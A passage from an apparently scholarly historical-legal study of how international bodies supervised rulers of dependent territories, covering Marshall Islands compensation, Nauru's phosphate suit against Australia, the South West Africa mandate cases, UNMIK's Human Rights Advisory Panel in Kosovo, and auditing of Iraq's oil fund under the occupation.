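| Utirik | $307 million | Nothing |
| Rongelap | $1,031 million | Nothing |

The Tribunal awarded about $2.3 billion, of which less than $4 million, or under 0.2 per cent, has been paid. The United States did not contest the claims at the Tribunal's hearings, so the awards may be higher than if it had. But the size of the compensation fund was not based on an assessment of damage either, because the two governments fixed it before the Tribunal existed, while the Marshall Islands was negotiating its way out of trusteeship. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the islanders' case in 2010. A renewed agreement, in force since 2024, provides $700 million for a trust fund that can help the affected atolls, but the United States still regards the legal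 claims as settled.

### Nauru: the trustee as customer

Nauru is an island of 21 square kilometres, and rich phosphate once covered about four-fifths of it. In 1919 Australia, Britain and New Zealand agreed to buy out the private company that mined it, for £3.5 million. They set up the British Phosphate Commissioners, with one commissioner from each government. Britain and Australia were each entitled to 42 per cent of the phosphate and New Zealand to 16 per cent, all at cost price. The agreement barred the governments from interfering in how the Commissioners ran the business. The administrator Australia appointed to the island therefore had little power over its only industry. The same three governments held the League mandate and, from 1947, the UN trusteeship, with Australia governing for all three.

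Australia and New Zealand gained from the phosphate through cheap fertiliser. Their farmers got it at cost, so the business made little profit for a supervisor to see. Any rise in the royalty paid to Nauruans made the fertiliser more expensive, so the governments that were supposed to protect the Nauruans as sellers had a conflicting interest as buyers.

The Trusteeship Council repeatedly asked for fuller accounts of the phosphate business, because nobody could judge whether the royalties were fair without knowing what the phosphate was worth. It also asked what would happen to the Nauruans once the deposits ran out. Mining left bare limestone pinnacles on which people could neither farm nor build. The United Nations survey records a visiting mission in 1959, and the later survey lists further missions in 1962 and 1965. Visitors could see the damage, but they could not work out a fair price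 from it.

For years both the Council and Australia expected the Nauruans to move. Australia offered them Curtis Island, off Queensland, but they turned it down in 1964 because they would have become Australians instead of a self-governing people. In 1965 and 1966 the General Assembly recommended that the ruler restore Nauru so that its people could live there. The second resolution asked for this whatever the cost, but the three governments did not do it.

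The three governments did agree in 1967 to sell the phosphate business to the Nauruans for A$21 million, and Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968. Head Chief Hammer DeRoburt told the Assembly's Fourth Committee that his people would restore any land mined after 1 July 1967, because they now received the proceeds. He argued that the three governments should restore the rest. The Assembly ended the trusteeship without settling that question.

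### Nauru goes to court

In May 1989 Nauru sued Australia before the International Court of Justice over the land mined before July 1967. It could do so as an independent state, whereas the Marshallese had not been able to sue under trusteeship. Nauru and Australia had also both accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Marshall Islands could not have sued its own former ruler, the United States, in the same way, because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it over an unrelated matter.

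Australia argued that Nauru had given up its claim in the 1967 agreement, that the Assembly had ended the trusteeship without reserving any claims, and that Nauru had waited too long. Its strongest objection was that any ruling against Australia would also judge Britain and New Zealand, which were not parties to the case. On 26 June 1992 the Court rejected these arguments, the last by nine votes to four. It held that it could judge Australia's responsibility without first deciding whether the other two governments were responsible. But it refused to consider Nauru's claim to a share of the Commissioners' overseas assets, because Nauru had raised it too late.

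The Court never ruled on whether Australia had breached its duties. In August 1993 Australia settled for A$107 million without admitting liability. It agreed to pay A$57 million in cash and A$50 million over twenty years, adjusted for inflation. Britain and New Zealand each contributed A$12 million, which reduced Australia's share to A$83 million.

Such a late payment did little to deter the breach. Even if an official in 1947 had known for certain that Australia would pay A$107 million in 1993, that loss would have been equivalent to about A$11 million in 1947, discounted at an illustrative 5 per cent a year. The payment was also far from certain, because Nauru first had to become independent, find a court with jurisdiction and win a divided vote there. Meanwhile, the three governments received the fertiliser every year. Closer inspection would have raised *p* without reducing that gain.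 An independent valuer setting the royalty would have reduced *g* directly, by making the governments pay nearer the market price.

The 1967 agreement reduced it further by giving the phosphate proceeds to the Nauruans. This did not save the land, because independent Nauru kept mining, restored very little and later lost most of the money it had invested for the future.

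## South West Africa: what happened when a ruler refused supervision

South Africa refused United Nations supervision, unlike the rulers of Nauru and the Marshall Islands, who accepted it but limited what it could achieve. South Africa had governed South West Africa, a former German colony, under a League mandate since 1920, and had resented the League's criticism of its war on the Bondelswarts. After the League dissolved in April 1946, South Africa and the UN disputed for more than forty years whether South Africa was still subject to international supervision. The territory became independent as Namibia on 21 March 1990.

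### A request to annex

In January 1946 South Africa told the UN General Assembly that it would consult the inhabitants, white and African, and submit its decision to the Assembly "for judgment". South African officials then held meetings with chiefs and their followers, without outside observers, and reported that 208,850 Africans favoured joining South Africa and 33,520 opposed it. Jan Smuts, the prime minister, argued for incorporation before the Assembly that November. In 1918 he had proposed letting the League take a mandate away from a ruler that flagrantly abused it.

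The Assembly refused in December and asked for a trusteeship agreement instead. According to the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), every other state with a mandate either placed its territory under trusteeship or offered it independence. South Africa dropped its plan to incorporate the territory but would not sign an agreement. The National Party, which introduced apartheid, came to power in 1948. The following year it gave the territory's white voters seats in the South African parliament and told the UN it would send no more reports, "in the interests of efficient administration".

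Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023) says South Africa began claiming in 1946 that the mandate had lapsed. In April of that year, however, its delegate told the League that the League's dissolution would in no way diminish South Africa's obligations, and in 1947 South Africa was still promising to send the UN reports. These assurances later became evidence against South Africa.

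### The 1950 opinion

The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which would not be binding. South Africa compared the mandate to a private contract in which one person acts for another, the principal. It argued that the League had been the principal and that the mandate ended when the League ceased to exist.

The International Court of Justice's *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) rejected the comparison. The League had only supervised the mandate, which existed for the benefit of the inhabitants, so their rights did not depend on the League's survival. South Africa's authority also came from the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, its right to govern had lapsed too. South Africa could not keep that right while denying the duties attached to it.

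It was harder to show that South Africa now had to report to the UN, because nobody had expressly transferred the League's supervisory role. The Court relied on three arguments:

- The duties would mean little without supervision, and the UN had a body able to do similar work.
- Article 80 of the UN Charter preserved the existing rights of peoples until a trusteeship agreement replaced the mandate.
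- Article 10 allowed the General Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it.

Twelve judges agreed. The other two, Arnold McNair and John Read, accepted that the mandate survived but found no legal basis for putting the UN in the League's place. They thought other states could still take South Africa to court over the mandate.

The Court also held, by eight votes to six, that South Africa did not have to place the territory under trusteeship, because the Charter provided for trusteeship by agreement and an agreement requires consent. Vice-President Guerrero objected that this made part of Article 80 meaningless. But the Court held unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status without UN consent, which ruled out lawful annexation.

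The opinion also limited UN supervision, which should not exceed the League's and should follow the League's procedure "as far as possible". South Africa therefore had fewer obligations than the rulers that had cooperated. Britain had to admit visiting missions to Tanganyika every three years, but South Africa could point out that the League had never inspected a mandate.

South Africa rejected even this lighter supervision. A UN committee offered a procedure modelled on the League's, including a new commission to replace the Permanent Mandates Commission. South Africa would deal only with Britain, France and the United States, as the surviving Allied powers of 1919, not with the UN. The negotiations ended without agreement in 1959.

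### Supervision without the ruler's help

In 1953 the Assembly set up a Committee on South West Africa to examine whatever information and petitions it could get. According to a later request to the Court, published on WorldCourts, a database of international rulings, the Assembly believed that it would fail the inhabitants if it did not take over the League's role. But the Court's 1950 opinion left room to argue about each departure from League practice.

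The first dispute was about voting. The League Council had normally needed unanimity, whereas the UN General Assembly decided important questions by a two-thirds majority. South Africa argued that this made supervision stricter, since a ruler could no longer block a decision. In 1955 the Court unanimously allowed the two-thirds rule. It reasoned that the limit on supervision applied to what the supervisor could require of the ruler, and that the Assembly had to vote under the UN Charter.

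The next dispute was about oral hearings, which the League had refused to petitioners. In 1956 the International Court of Justice held by eight votes to five that the Committee could grant them if the Assembly thought them necessary for effective supervision. The Court reasoned that the League Council had the power to allow hearings, though it chose not to, and that the Assembly had inherited that power. It also denied that hearings would put a heavier burden on South Africa. The Committee was already reading petitions without South Africa's comments, and without hearings it might believe untested claims.

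The League's rules had required South Africa to forward petitions. When it would not, the Committee adopted a rule that let it accept them directly, so South Africa's refusal removed one of its own protections. The Assembly had also been hearing Michael Scott, an Anglican priest who spoke for Herero leaders whom South Africa would not allow to travel. The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (1955) records that the Assembly sent his statements to the Committee that December, on a day when it passed ten resolutions about the territory. The supervisor now had more contact with the governed people than the League had ever had, but it could not check their accounts in the territory or make South Africa respond.

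### Ethiopia and Liberia go to court

In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa under the mandate's disputes clause over apartheid in the territory and the refusal to report. Unlike the earlier advisory opinions, a judgment would bind South Africa, and if Ethiopia and Liberia won, they could ask the UN Security Council to enforce it. In 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case.

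Public hearings ran from March to November 1965. South Africa called witnesses to defend its policy and proposed that the judges inspect the territory. The Court declined, according to a digest of the judgment by Bishop, an American lawyer. Ethiopia and Liberia had by then based their case on the laws themselves. They argued that distributing rights and burdens by race was unlawful whatever its effects, so the judges did not need to see the effects.

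On 18 July 1966 the Court split seven to seven, and its president, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote to reject the claims. The International Court of Justice held in *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* that the two states had no "legal right or interest" in the subject of their claims. Under the judgment, a state could sue over duties in a mandate that protected its own interests, such as the right of its missionaries to enter and work. But the ruler owed its duties towards the inhabitants to the League as a whole, and only the League could call it to account for them. Liberia therefore could not sue over laws that confined most of the population to reserves.

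This result was hard to reconcile with 1962, when the Court had already considered whether the two states could bring the case. The main change was in which judges sat. Of the seven judges who dissented in 1962, six were still sitting, and all six voted against Ethiopia and Liberia in 1966. One judge from the earlier majority had died, and another was ill. Sir Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, who had been a judge in the 1950s and returned to the Court after the 1962 judgment, did not sit either. An account on South African History Online, strongly hostile to Spender, alleges that Spender put heavy pressure on Khan to withdraw. Khan's vote would have broken the tie, and in 1971 he presided over the Court when it ruled against South Africa.

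The International Commission of Jurists' *South West Africa* (1966) reports criticism of the judgment from around the world. At a meeting of AALCO, where Asian and African governments discuss legal questions, Iraq's delegate called the decision "against freedom, justice and peace". The Nation recalls that many states threatened to leave the Court. The South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), the main independence movement, said that Namibians now had to free themselves by force. The judgment discredited the peaceful alternative, though it did not start the war, because SWAPO's fighters had been entering the territory since 1965. Their first clash with South African police came on 26 August 1966, less than six weeks after the judgment.

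### Ending the mandate

On 27 October 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate terminated and took direct responsibility for the territory. The vote was 114 to 2, with South Africa and Portugal against and Britain, France and Malawi abstaining. South Africa ignored a deadline to leave, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the Court what this meant for other states.

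The International Court of Justice first had to decide whether anyone could revoke a mandate, since the Covenant had no provision for revocation. South Africa argued that the drafters had left it out deliberately, and that the League could not have revoked the mandate without South Africa's own vote. The judges replied that the right to end an agreement after a serious breach exists unless the parties exclude it. They quoted Smuts's 1918 proposal to show that revocation had been part of the mandate idea from the beginning. They also rejected the argument about South Africa's vote, because requiring the wrongdoer's consent would make revocation impossible.

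Another objection was that the Assembly was a political body and had acted as judge in its own cause. The Court answered South Africa by relying on the 1966 judgment, which had left disputes about a ruler's conduct to the ruler and the League's political organs. It reasoned that if individual states could not sue, and the Assembly could not act as successor to those organs, nobody would have a remedy.

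South Africa wanted to submit evidence that apartheid served the inhabitants' welfare, and proposed a plebiscite supervised jointly by itself and the Court. The Court refused both. Nobody disputed that South Africa had stopped reporting in 1949, and refusing supervision was in itself a serious breach. The apartheid laws were public, and enforcing distinctions based only on race violated the Charter whatever the intention. After the Bondelswarts affair, the League's Commission had struggled to judge killings on evidence supplied by the ruler. The Court avoided that difficulty by relying on facts that South Africa could not hide. This approach also gave South Africa grounds to complain that the judges had condemned its policy without examining the results and ignored an offer to ask the inhabitants. But a plebiscite held while South Africa controlled the police, the chiefs' salaries and the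 right to travel would have been weak evidence of consent.

By thirteen votes to two, the Court held that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. By eleven votes to four, it held that UN members must not recognise South Africa's rule or help to maintain it. They had to:

- refuse to make treaties with South Africa on Namibia's behalf;
- withdraw any consuls from the territory;
- avoid economic dealings that might entrench South African control.

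The Court made an exception for acts that people needed in ordinary life, such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because treating those as void would have punished the inhabitants for the ruler's breach.

| Year | Question before the Court | Answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Did the mandate's duties survive, including reports, now owed to the UN? | Yes | 12–2 |
| 1950 | Did South Africa have to accept trusteeship? | No | 8–6 |
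| 1955 | Could the Assembly decide by a two-thirds majority? | Yes | Unanimous |
| 1956 | Could petitioners have oral hearings? | Yes | 8–5 |
| 1962 | Could the Court hear the case brought by Ethiopia and Liberia? | Yes | 8–7 |
| 1966 | Did they have a legal right in the matter? | No | 7–7, casting vote |
| 1971 | Did South Africa have to withdraw? | Yes | 13–2 |
| 1971 | Did other states have to deny recognition? | Yes | 11–4 |

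The judges wrote in the opinion that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it" but is a necessary first step.

### A government without a territory

In 1967 the UN General Assembly created a council, later known as the UN Council for Namibia, to administer the territory until independence. South Africa refused to let the Council's members land in 1968, so the Council worked from New York. It issued travel documents to Namibian exiles, represented Namibia in international organisations, and set up an institute in Zambia that trained future civil servants. The Assembly, as supervisor, was trying to replace South Africa as ruler, but the Council controlled no land, police or taxes.

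On 27 September 1974 the Council adopted Decree No. 1 on natural resources, which forbade anyone to mine or export Namibian minerals without the Council's permission and allowed it to seize unlicensed cargoes in trust for the Namibian people. But the Council could not seize anything without the help of national courts and customs officers. Britain did not recognise the Council's authority, and British reactors used uranium from the Rössing mine, which opened in 1976. The Council first tested the decree in court in 1987, when it sued the Dutch state and the uranium company Urenco in the Netherlands, but Namibia became independent before there was a judgment.

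The decree may still have made investors more cautious. A mining company had to consider whether an independent government would honour a licence from South Africa. The United States had already begun to discourage new investment in 1970, and had warned that it would not protect rights acquired from South Africa after 1966 against the claims of a future lawful government. But production at Rössing continued throughout the dispute.

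Sanctions were the obvious way to press South Africa to accept supervision. But Britain, France and the United States had large investments there and saw the country as an ally against communism, and they vetoed mandatory measures over Namibia in 1975, 1976 and 1981. The Security Council did impose an arms embargo in 1977, but in response to South Africa's conduct at home and towards its neighbours. In the mid-1980s, foreign banks stopped renewing loans and the US Congress passed trade sanctions, mainly because of repression inside South Africa.

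In the deterrence condition, *p*, the chance that the breach would come to light, was close to 1 throughout, because the laws were in print and petitioners described their effects every year. The loss *L* remained small because the states best able to increase it voted not to. South Africa's gain *g* was diamonds, uranium, land for white farmers and a buffer against hostile states to the north. The Court could do little about *g*, and it could affect *L* only by persuading other governments to act.

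### Resolution 435 and the war in Angola

Having vetoed sanctions, the Western powers needed to offer an alternative. In 1977 five Western members of the Security Council (Britain, Canada, France, the United States and West Germany) began negotiating with South Africa and SWAPO. Their plan became Resolution 435 in September 1978. It provided for a ceasefire, a UN force, and elections to an assembly that would write a constitution. South Africa's administrator would organise the vote, but a UN special representative had to be satisfied that every stage was fair.

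South Africa had accepted the plan in principle that April, but in December it held its own election without SWAPO or the UN. No foreign government recognised the result. South Africa argued that the UN could not be impartial because the Assembly had recognised SWAPO as the "sole and authentic representative" of the Namibian people. The objection was reasonable, since the UN proposed to supervise an election between SWAPO and its rivals, and the negotiators later obtained undertakings of impartiality from the UN. But South Africa also used the objection to gain time.

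In 1981 the new US administration added a condition for Namibia's independence, the withdrawal of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola. Neither the Court nor the Security Council had ever required this. The troops had been there since 1975, helping Angola's government fight South African forces and Angolan rebels. The condition offered South Africa a security gain in return for leaving Namibia, but also gave it another reason to stay until the Cubans left. Namibia's independence now depended on a war between other states, even though its people's legal right to it was no longer in doubt.

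The fighting in Angola made South Africa more willing to settle. In 1987 and 1988 South African troops and their rebel allies failed to take the Angolan town of Cuito Cuanavale, and Cuba then moved a large force towards the Namibian border. South Africa was losing white conscripts, whose deaths mattered to its voters, and the arms embargo made lost aircraft hard to replace. It was also short of foreign credit. The Soviet Union, which paid for much of Angola's war, wanted to reduce its commitments abroad. On 22 December 1988 Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed an agreement in New York. South Africa would carry out Resolution 435 from 1 April 1989, and Cuba would withdraw about 50,000 troops over 27 months.

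The transition had just begun when SWAPO fighters crossed the border on 1 April. Few UN troops had arrived, and the UN agreed to let South African units leave their bases to stop the fighters. More than 300 people died in the fighting. The UN mission eventually grew to almost 8,000 people, who monitored the police, helped refugees return and pressed the administrator to repeal discriminatory laws. About 97 per cent of registered voters took part in the November election. SWAPO won 57 per cent of the vote and 41 of the 72 seats, short of the two-thirds it needed to write the constitution alone.

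### What the legal findings contributed

The war, its cost and the diplomacy over Angola explain the date of independence better than the law does. South Africa's legal position was the same in 1988 as in 1971, but its military and financial position had worsened. The Nation similarly attributes fundamental change to internal forces and struggles. A rough comparison is Rhodesia, whose white minority government also defied the UN but faced comprehensive mandatory sanctions from 1968 as well as a guerrilla war. It gave way to majority rule in 1980, ten years before Namibia became independent, although Namibia had far more court rulings in its favour. Rhodesia's government was also much weaker than South Africa's, so sanctions cannot account for the whole difference.

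The law had more influence on what South Africa eventually had to give up. In 1971 its lawyer told the Court that "no legal provision prevents its annexing South West Africa", but South Africa never formally annexed the territory. It tried to divide the territory into ethnic homelands and install cooperative local governments, but no other state accepted them. Even the Western powers, which were willing to veto sanctions, negotiated for a single independent state and a UN-supervised election. Without the mandate, they could have treated the territory as a South African province and its war as a domestic rebellion.

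The port of Walvis Bay, on Namibia's coast, was the country's only deep-water harbour, but it was never part of the mandate because Britain had annexed it in 1878, before the Germans arrived. South Africa had administered the port together with South West Africa for decades. It left the mandated territory in 1990 but kept the port until 1994, when white rule in South Africa was ending.

The findings also helped people inside the territory. Nine days after the 1971 opinion, the leaders of two Lutheran churches with mainly black congregations wrote an open letter to South Africa's prime minister, calling for independence and condemning his government's human rights record. That December, thousands of contract workers went on strike against a labour system that bound them to one employer and separated them from their families. Their grievances were much older than the opinion, but the strike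 made it harder for South Africa to claim that the inhabitants wanted its rule.

None of this protected anyone at the time. South Africa responded to the strike by imposing emergency regulations in the north, where it detained people without trial. It stayed in the territory for another eighteen years after the 1971 opinion, and children grew up there under the laws the Court had condemned.

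## Checks on the United Nations in Kosovo and on the occupying powers in Iraq

In June 1999, after eleven weeks of NATO bombing, Yugoslavia withdrew its army, police and officials from Kosovo, a province with an Albanian majority and a Serb minority. Security Council Resolution 1244 put a United Nations mission, UNMIK, in charge, and a separate NATO-led force, KFOR, helped to keep order. The UN now governed Kosovo in practice, unlike Namibia, which it had claimed to govern from 1967 without ever controlling any of the land. It had supervised other rulers since 1946 and now had to decide who would supervise its own mission. In 2003 it helped to check the United States and Britain, which were occupying Iraq and controlled the country's oil revenue.

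### A United Nations government

UNMIK's first regulation gave its head, the Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General, all legislative and executive power and control of the courts. The same official could issue a law, direct the police who enforced it, and appoint or dismiss judges. UNMIK's justice department used this control to have the courts suspend thousands of property claims, most of which then waited at least four years for proceedings to begin.

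UNMIK required everyone in public office to observe international human rights standards, but a regulation of August 2000 made the mission itself immune from any legal process, and its staff immune for whatever they said or did in their official capacity. The Secretary-General could lift a staff member's immunity so that a court could try that person. In 2004 UNMIK's principal deputy head noted that the Secretary-General had done so in a significant number of cases.

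UN immunity exists to stop a host government from putting pressure on the organisation. Kosovo's ombudsperson objected in 2001 that this reason did not apply to UNMIK, because UNMIK was the government. "No democratic state operating under the rule of law affords itself total immunity", he wrote. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights held that UNMIK's acts were the UN's own and that it had no jurisdiction over the UN.

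### The Ombudsperson

UNMIK created the Ombudsperson Institution in June 2000 to investigate complaints against both the mission and local authorities. The first ombudsperson, the Polish human rights lawyer Marek Nowicki, could visit prisons and make recommendations but could not issue binding decisions, and UNMIK often did not cooperate. He told a Council of Europe committee in 2004 that he had to report a violation to the Special Representative, who was ultimately in charge of the office that had committed it.

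In February 2006 UNMIK turned the office into a local institution and ended its authority over the mission. A second complaints body was supposed to take over, but it did not meet until November 2007. Amnesty International and two other groups pointed out that neither body handled complaints against UNMIK for almost two years.

Much of this history comes from the final report of the second body, the Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016). Nowicki was the panel's presiding member, so the report is partly his own account of both institutions, and its tone is openly bitter about UNMIK. But it quotes internal UN memos that support many of its complaints.

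### A panel that could only advise

Pressure for a stronger check came mainly from the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the European Court belongs. By January 2005 UNMIK was considering whether to accept the European Court's jurisdiction, agree to a new human rights court for Kosovo, or set up an advisory panel. The Special Representative recommended the panel because he thought the other two options would conflict with the mission's immunity, and UN headquarters agreed.

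The Council of Europe's legal advisers had also suggested an advisory panel as a temporary measure, but they wanted UNMIK to commit to accepting the findings unless there were extraordinary reasons not to. The regulation of March 2006 contained no such commitment. It gave the Special Representative "exclusive authority and discretion" over whether to act on a finding, and let him decide whether UNMIK staff would testify. Although the Panel's powers were weak, its three members had some independence from UNMIK because the president of the European Court nominated them.

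The Panel could consider only violations from 23 April 2005 onwards, unless an earlier one was still continuing. UNMIK's lawyers said evidence about older events was no longer reliable enough. The date excluded most of UNMIK's first six years, including the riots of March 2004, in which 19 people died and UNMIK struggled to restore order. The Panel had no authority over KFOR.

The exception for continuing violations let the Panel consider some older crimes. Under European case law, a failure to investigate a suspicious death is a breach that continues for as long as the failure does. The Panel could therefore examine what UNMIK's police had done since April 2005 about a killing in 1999, though not whether UNMIK should have prevented it. It found that UNMIK had not properly investigated 233 cases of missing or murdered people. The members recognised the failures as systemic only after reading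 dozens of police files, which they could request but could not compel UNMIK to produce.

One planned hearing led UNMIK to restrict the Panel further. In February 2007 Romanian police under UNMIK's command fired rubber bullets at demonstrators in Pristina, killing two. The Panel wanted to hear the case in public at the district court. The Special Representative refused, because people might think "that a court is sitting over UNMIK". Another venue fell through days before the hearing in March 2009, so the Panel met the two sides in private in its office container at UNMIK headquarters.

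That October, the Special Representative issued a directive that:

- confined public hearings to clarifying facts, with no legal argument;
- barred all complaints that arrived after 31 March 2010;
- barred any complaint that the UN's internal claims process might cover, including complaints the Panel had already accepted.

The Panel had to set the shooting case aside and did not decide it until 2015, when it found that the police had used more force than was absolutely necessary.

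### What the Panel's findings achieved

The Panel received 527 complaints, 352 of them in 2009, and most came from Kosovo Serbs. Its office was inside UNMIK's guarded compound, and the Albanian version of its television advertisement never aired, which may partly explain why so few Albanians complained. bne IntelliNews reported that many more people wanted to complain after the cut-off date.

The Panel issued 335 opinions that found violations. In the missing-persons cases it usually recommended a public apology, compensation and continued investigation. The Special Representative sent each family a form letter of regret. He refused compensation for mental suffering because a 1998 General Assembly resolution allowed UN missions to pay only for material damage or physical harm. He later asked for a mechanism to pay for such suffering, but nobody set one up.

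According to the final report, UNMIK wrote to the European Union mission that had taken over the police and courts, asking it to follow up the cases, but the Panel knew of no results. The report's statement that UNMIK followed none of the recommendations is therefore slightly too strong. The Human Rights Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2011* describes smooth cooperation and punctual, professional replies from UNMIK, but replying on time was much easier for UNMIK than paying compensation would have been. In its last annual report, which Prishtina Insight quotes, the Panel called the process "a human rights minstrel show".

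### The lead-contaminated camps

In 1999 thousands of Roma fled attacks by Albanian armed groups and the fighting between those groups and Serbian forces. Some ended up in camps in northern Mitrovica, near the Trepča mining and smelting complex, where lead contaminated the soil. The camps stayed open until 2010. According to UNMIK (2016), 138 former residents from the Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian communities complained to the Panel of lead poisoning and other health problems.

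The residents complained in 2008, but the Special Representative's directive forced the Panel to reject the case while the UN's internal claims process considered it. In 2011 UN lawyers turned down the claims, saying they amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. This left the residents without a remedy for the kind of failure a government should have to answer for. The Panel then reopened the case.

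The Panel found in its 2016 opinion that lead contamination and poor living conditions had posed a real and immediate threat to the residents' lives for more than ten years. UNMIK had known early on that lead was especially dangerous to children and pregnant women. But it had carried out the World Health Organization's most important preventive measures only briefly or not at all, and residents had received suitable treatment for only a few months. The Panel accepted that UNMIK faced a heavy burden just after the war, but did not think this excused a decade of exposure. It also found racial prejudice in the response of UNMIK, which had partly blamed the residents' "unhealthy" way of life.

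The Panel recommended a public apology and compensation. UN human rights experts also urged the UN to pay (UN News, *Rights experts urge UN to compensate displaced Roma poisoned in camps*, 2016). The 1998 rule was a weaker excuse here, because lead poisoning is physical harm. On 28 April 2016 the Special Representative expressed regret. In May 2017 the Secretary-General announced a trust fund for community projects, but it did not compensate individuals, and governments gave it almost nothing.

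The Trusteeship Council, which examined petitions, was at least separate from the British or French officials who governed. In Kosovo, the Special Representative answered complaints against UNMIK, made the rules for hearing them and decided how to respond to the results. He reported to the Security Council every quarter, but the Panel found that his reports left out important findings against the mission. The Security Council therefore could not rely on these reports to learn how its mission was treating people.

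### Iraq's oil money

The occupying powers governed Iraq through the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), under an American administrator, Paul Bremer. UN sanctions still restricted Iraqi oil sales, so the CPA needed a Security Council resolution before it could export oil normally. Resolution 1483, adopted on 22 May 2003, lifted most of the sanctions but attached conditions to the oil income.

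Money from oil exports had to go into a new Development Fund for Iraq, except for 5 per cent set aside for victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The fund also received Iraqi assets frozen abroad and surplus money from the UN's earlier oil-for-food programme. The CPA could spend it on relief, reconstruction, disarmament, civil administration and other purposes that benefited Iraqis. Independent accountants had to audit the fund and the oil sales, under an International Advisory and Monitoring Board.

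The UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development each appointed one member of the board. Iraqis attended as observers from March 2004, but Iraq had no full member until after the CPA was dissolved. The board had a right to see all relevant records and staff and could order special audits. But the CPA nominated the auditor, subject to the board's approval, and any change that materially affected the CPA's rights required its consent.

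| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2003 | Resolution 1483; the fund begins |
| 21 October 2003 | The four institutions approve the board's terms of reference |
| 5 December 2003 | The board meets for the first time |
| 24 March 2004 | The board approves the accounting firm KPMG as auditor |
| 28 June 2004 | The CPA dissolves |
| 14 July 2004 | KPMG presents its first audit reports |

Negotiating the terms of reference with the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) took five months. The first audit reports arrived sixteen days after the CPA dissolved, too late for it to correct anything.

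### What the auditors found and what they could not see

In its report on the CPA period, the International Advisory and Monitoring Board said that the proceeds of known oil sales reached the fund, apart from barter deals and about $20 million that went into an account of Iraq's state oil marketing company. But Iraq lacked adequate meters to compare the oil it extracted with the oil it sold. The CPA believed that smugglers had taken some, especially in the first months, but could not estimate how much. It set money aside for meters but had not concluded a contract by June 2004, a delay it blamed on security and technical problems. In December 2005 the board's chairman still listed missing meters among the board's main concerns.

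The CPA also allowed Iraq to trade oil products for electricity and other goods from its neighbours. These deals never appeared in the fund's accounts. The board calculated that the 5 per cent share of these deals for the victims in Kuwait would have been $16.5 million, which implies that the oil products were worth about $331 million. Because the deals had no cash price, it was hard to tell whether Iraq had received fair value.

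KPMG found poor record-keeping at the CPA and incomplete payroll records at Iraqi ministries. The auditors received permission to enter the ministries only in August 2004, the Kurdish regional government refused to show them its accounts, and fighting kept them out of two ministries.

The hardest dispute was over contracts that the US government had awarded without competition to Kellogg, Brown and Root, a subsidiary of the American company Halliburton. In April 2004 the board asked for the Pentagon's own audits of these contracts. It kept asking until October, when it received copies that the Pentagon's auditors had redacted to protect commercial information. Even these copies, which covered $812 million of work, described overstated and unsupported costs. The board had a right to see all relevant records but no way to enforce that right against the Pentagon.

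The board wanted a special audit and eventually agreed that the US government would commission it. The Open Society Foundations (2004) thought this seemed to settle the long dispute over access. The government under examination would therefore hire the auditors, although the board agreed the terms and the results were to be public. The board received the special audits in October 2005, according to Global Trade Review's *Iraq Development Fund sets record straight*. UN News' *US should ‘seek resolution’ with Iraq over Kellogg, Brown and Root contract* (2005) reports that in December the board called on the United States to settle with Iraq over a $1.4 billion contract. The board could not order repayment, and in February 2006 the US Army decided to pay Kellogg, Brown and Root all but about $10 million of the $263 million in costs that Pentagon auditors had questioned on its oil work in Iraq.

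### The American inspector general

The US Congress had its own auditor, the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR). The Pentagon had hired an accounting firm for the special audit the board requested, but SIGIR also examined the fund separately. In January 2005 it reported that the CPA had not properly controlled $8.8 billion it had passed to Iraqi ministries. One ministry's payroll listed 8,206 guards, of whom officials could confirm only 602. Bremer replied that the auditors expected Western accounting in the middle of a war. His objection had some merit, since looters had wrecked many of the ministries. The report showed that the CPA could not say where the money went, but it did not establish that all of it was stolen.

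The inspector general also had criminal investigators. They helped convict Robert Stein, a CPA finance official in Hilla who had steered contracts to an American businessman for bribes. A US court sentenced Stein to nine years in prison. The international board had no comparable power, and Iraqi courts could not have tried Stein, because the CPA had given its staff immunity from them.

### Complaints and audits compared

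| | Complaints panel in Kosovo | Audit board in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| From founding resolution to first meeting | More than eight years | More than six months |
| What began an inquiry | A victim's complaint | A regular audit or the board's own request |
| What it could see | One person's treatment and the official file on it | Payments, contracts and financial controls |
| Who could obstruct it | The Special Representative | The CPA, US agencies, ministries and regional governments |
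| What followed a finding | A letter of regret | Publicity, a special audit and a request to settle |

The Panel relied on alarms, meaning complaints from individuals, and the audit board relied on patrols, meaning audits. Audits were better suited to oil smuggling, which made all Iraqis poorer but gave no individual a case to bring to a panel. But KPMG mainly checked whether the CPA had authorised a payment, whether the intended recipient had received it and whether that recipient had adequate controls. A villager could have told the auditors that a school had been paid for but never built, but the board had no procedure for hearing from villagers. Similarly, an audit of UNMIK's budget would not have shown that its police had stopped looking for a missing person.

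Auditors could also draw conclusions from what was missing. The lack of meters was itself a finding, and they did not have to prove that anyone had stolen oil. The Panel sometimes reasoned the same way, treating a nearly empty police file as evidence that nobody had investigated, but it could do so only when UNMIK handed over the file.

Neither body could force a ruler to pay, but others could use the audits more easily than the Panel's opinions. Members of the US Congress cited KPMG's figures against their own government, and Iraq's interim government set up a committee to follow up the recommendations. The Panel's opinions concerned UNMIK, which was not controlled by any parliament or removable by voters. Amnesty International and the Council of Europe took up the opinions but could not withhold the mission's budget.

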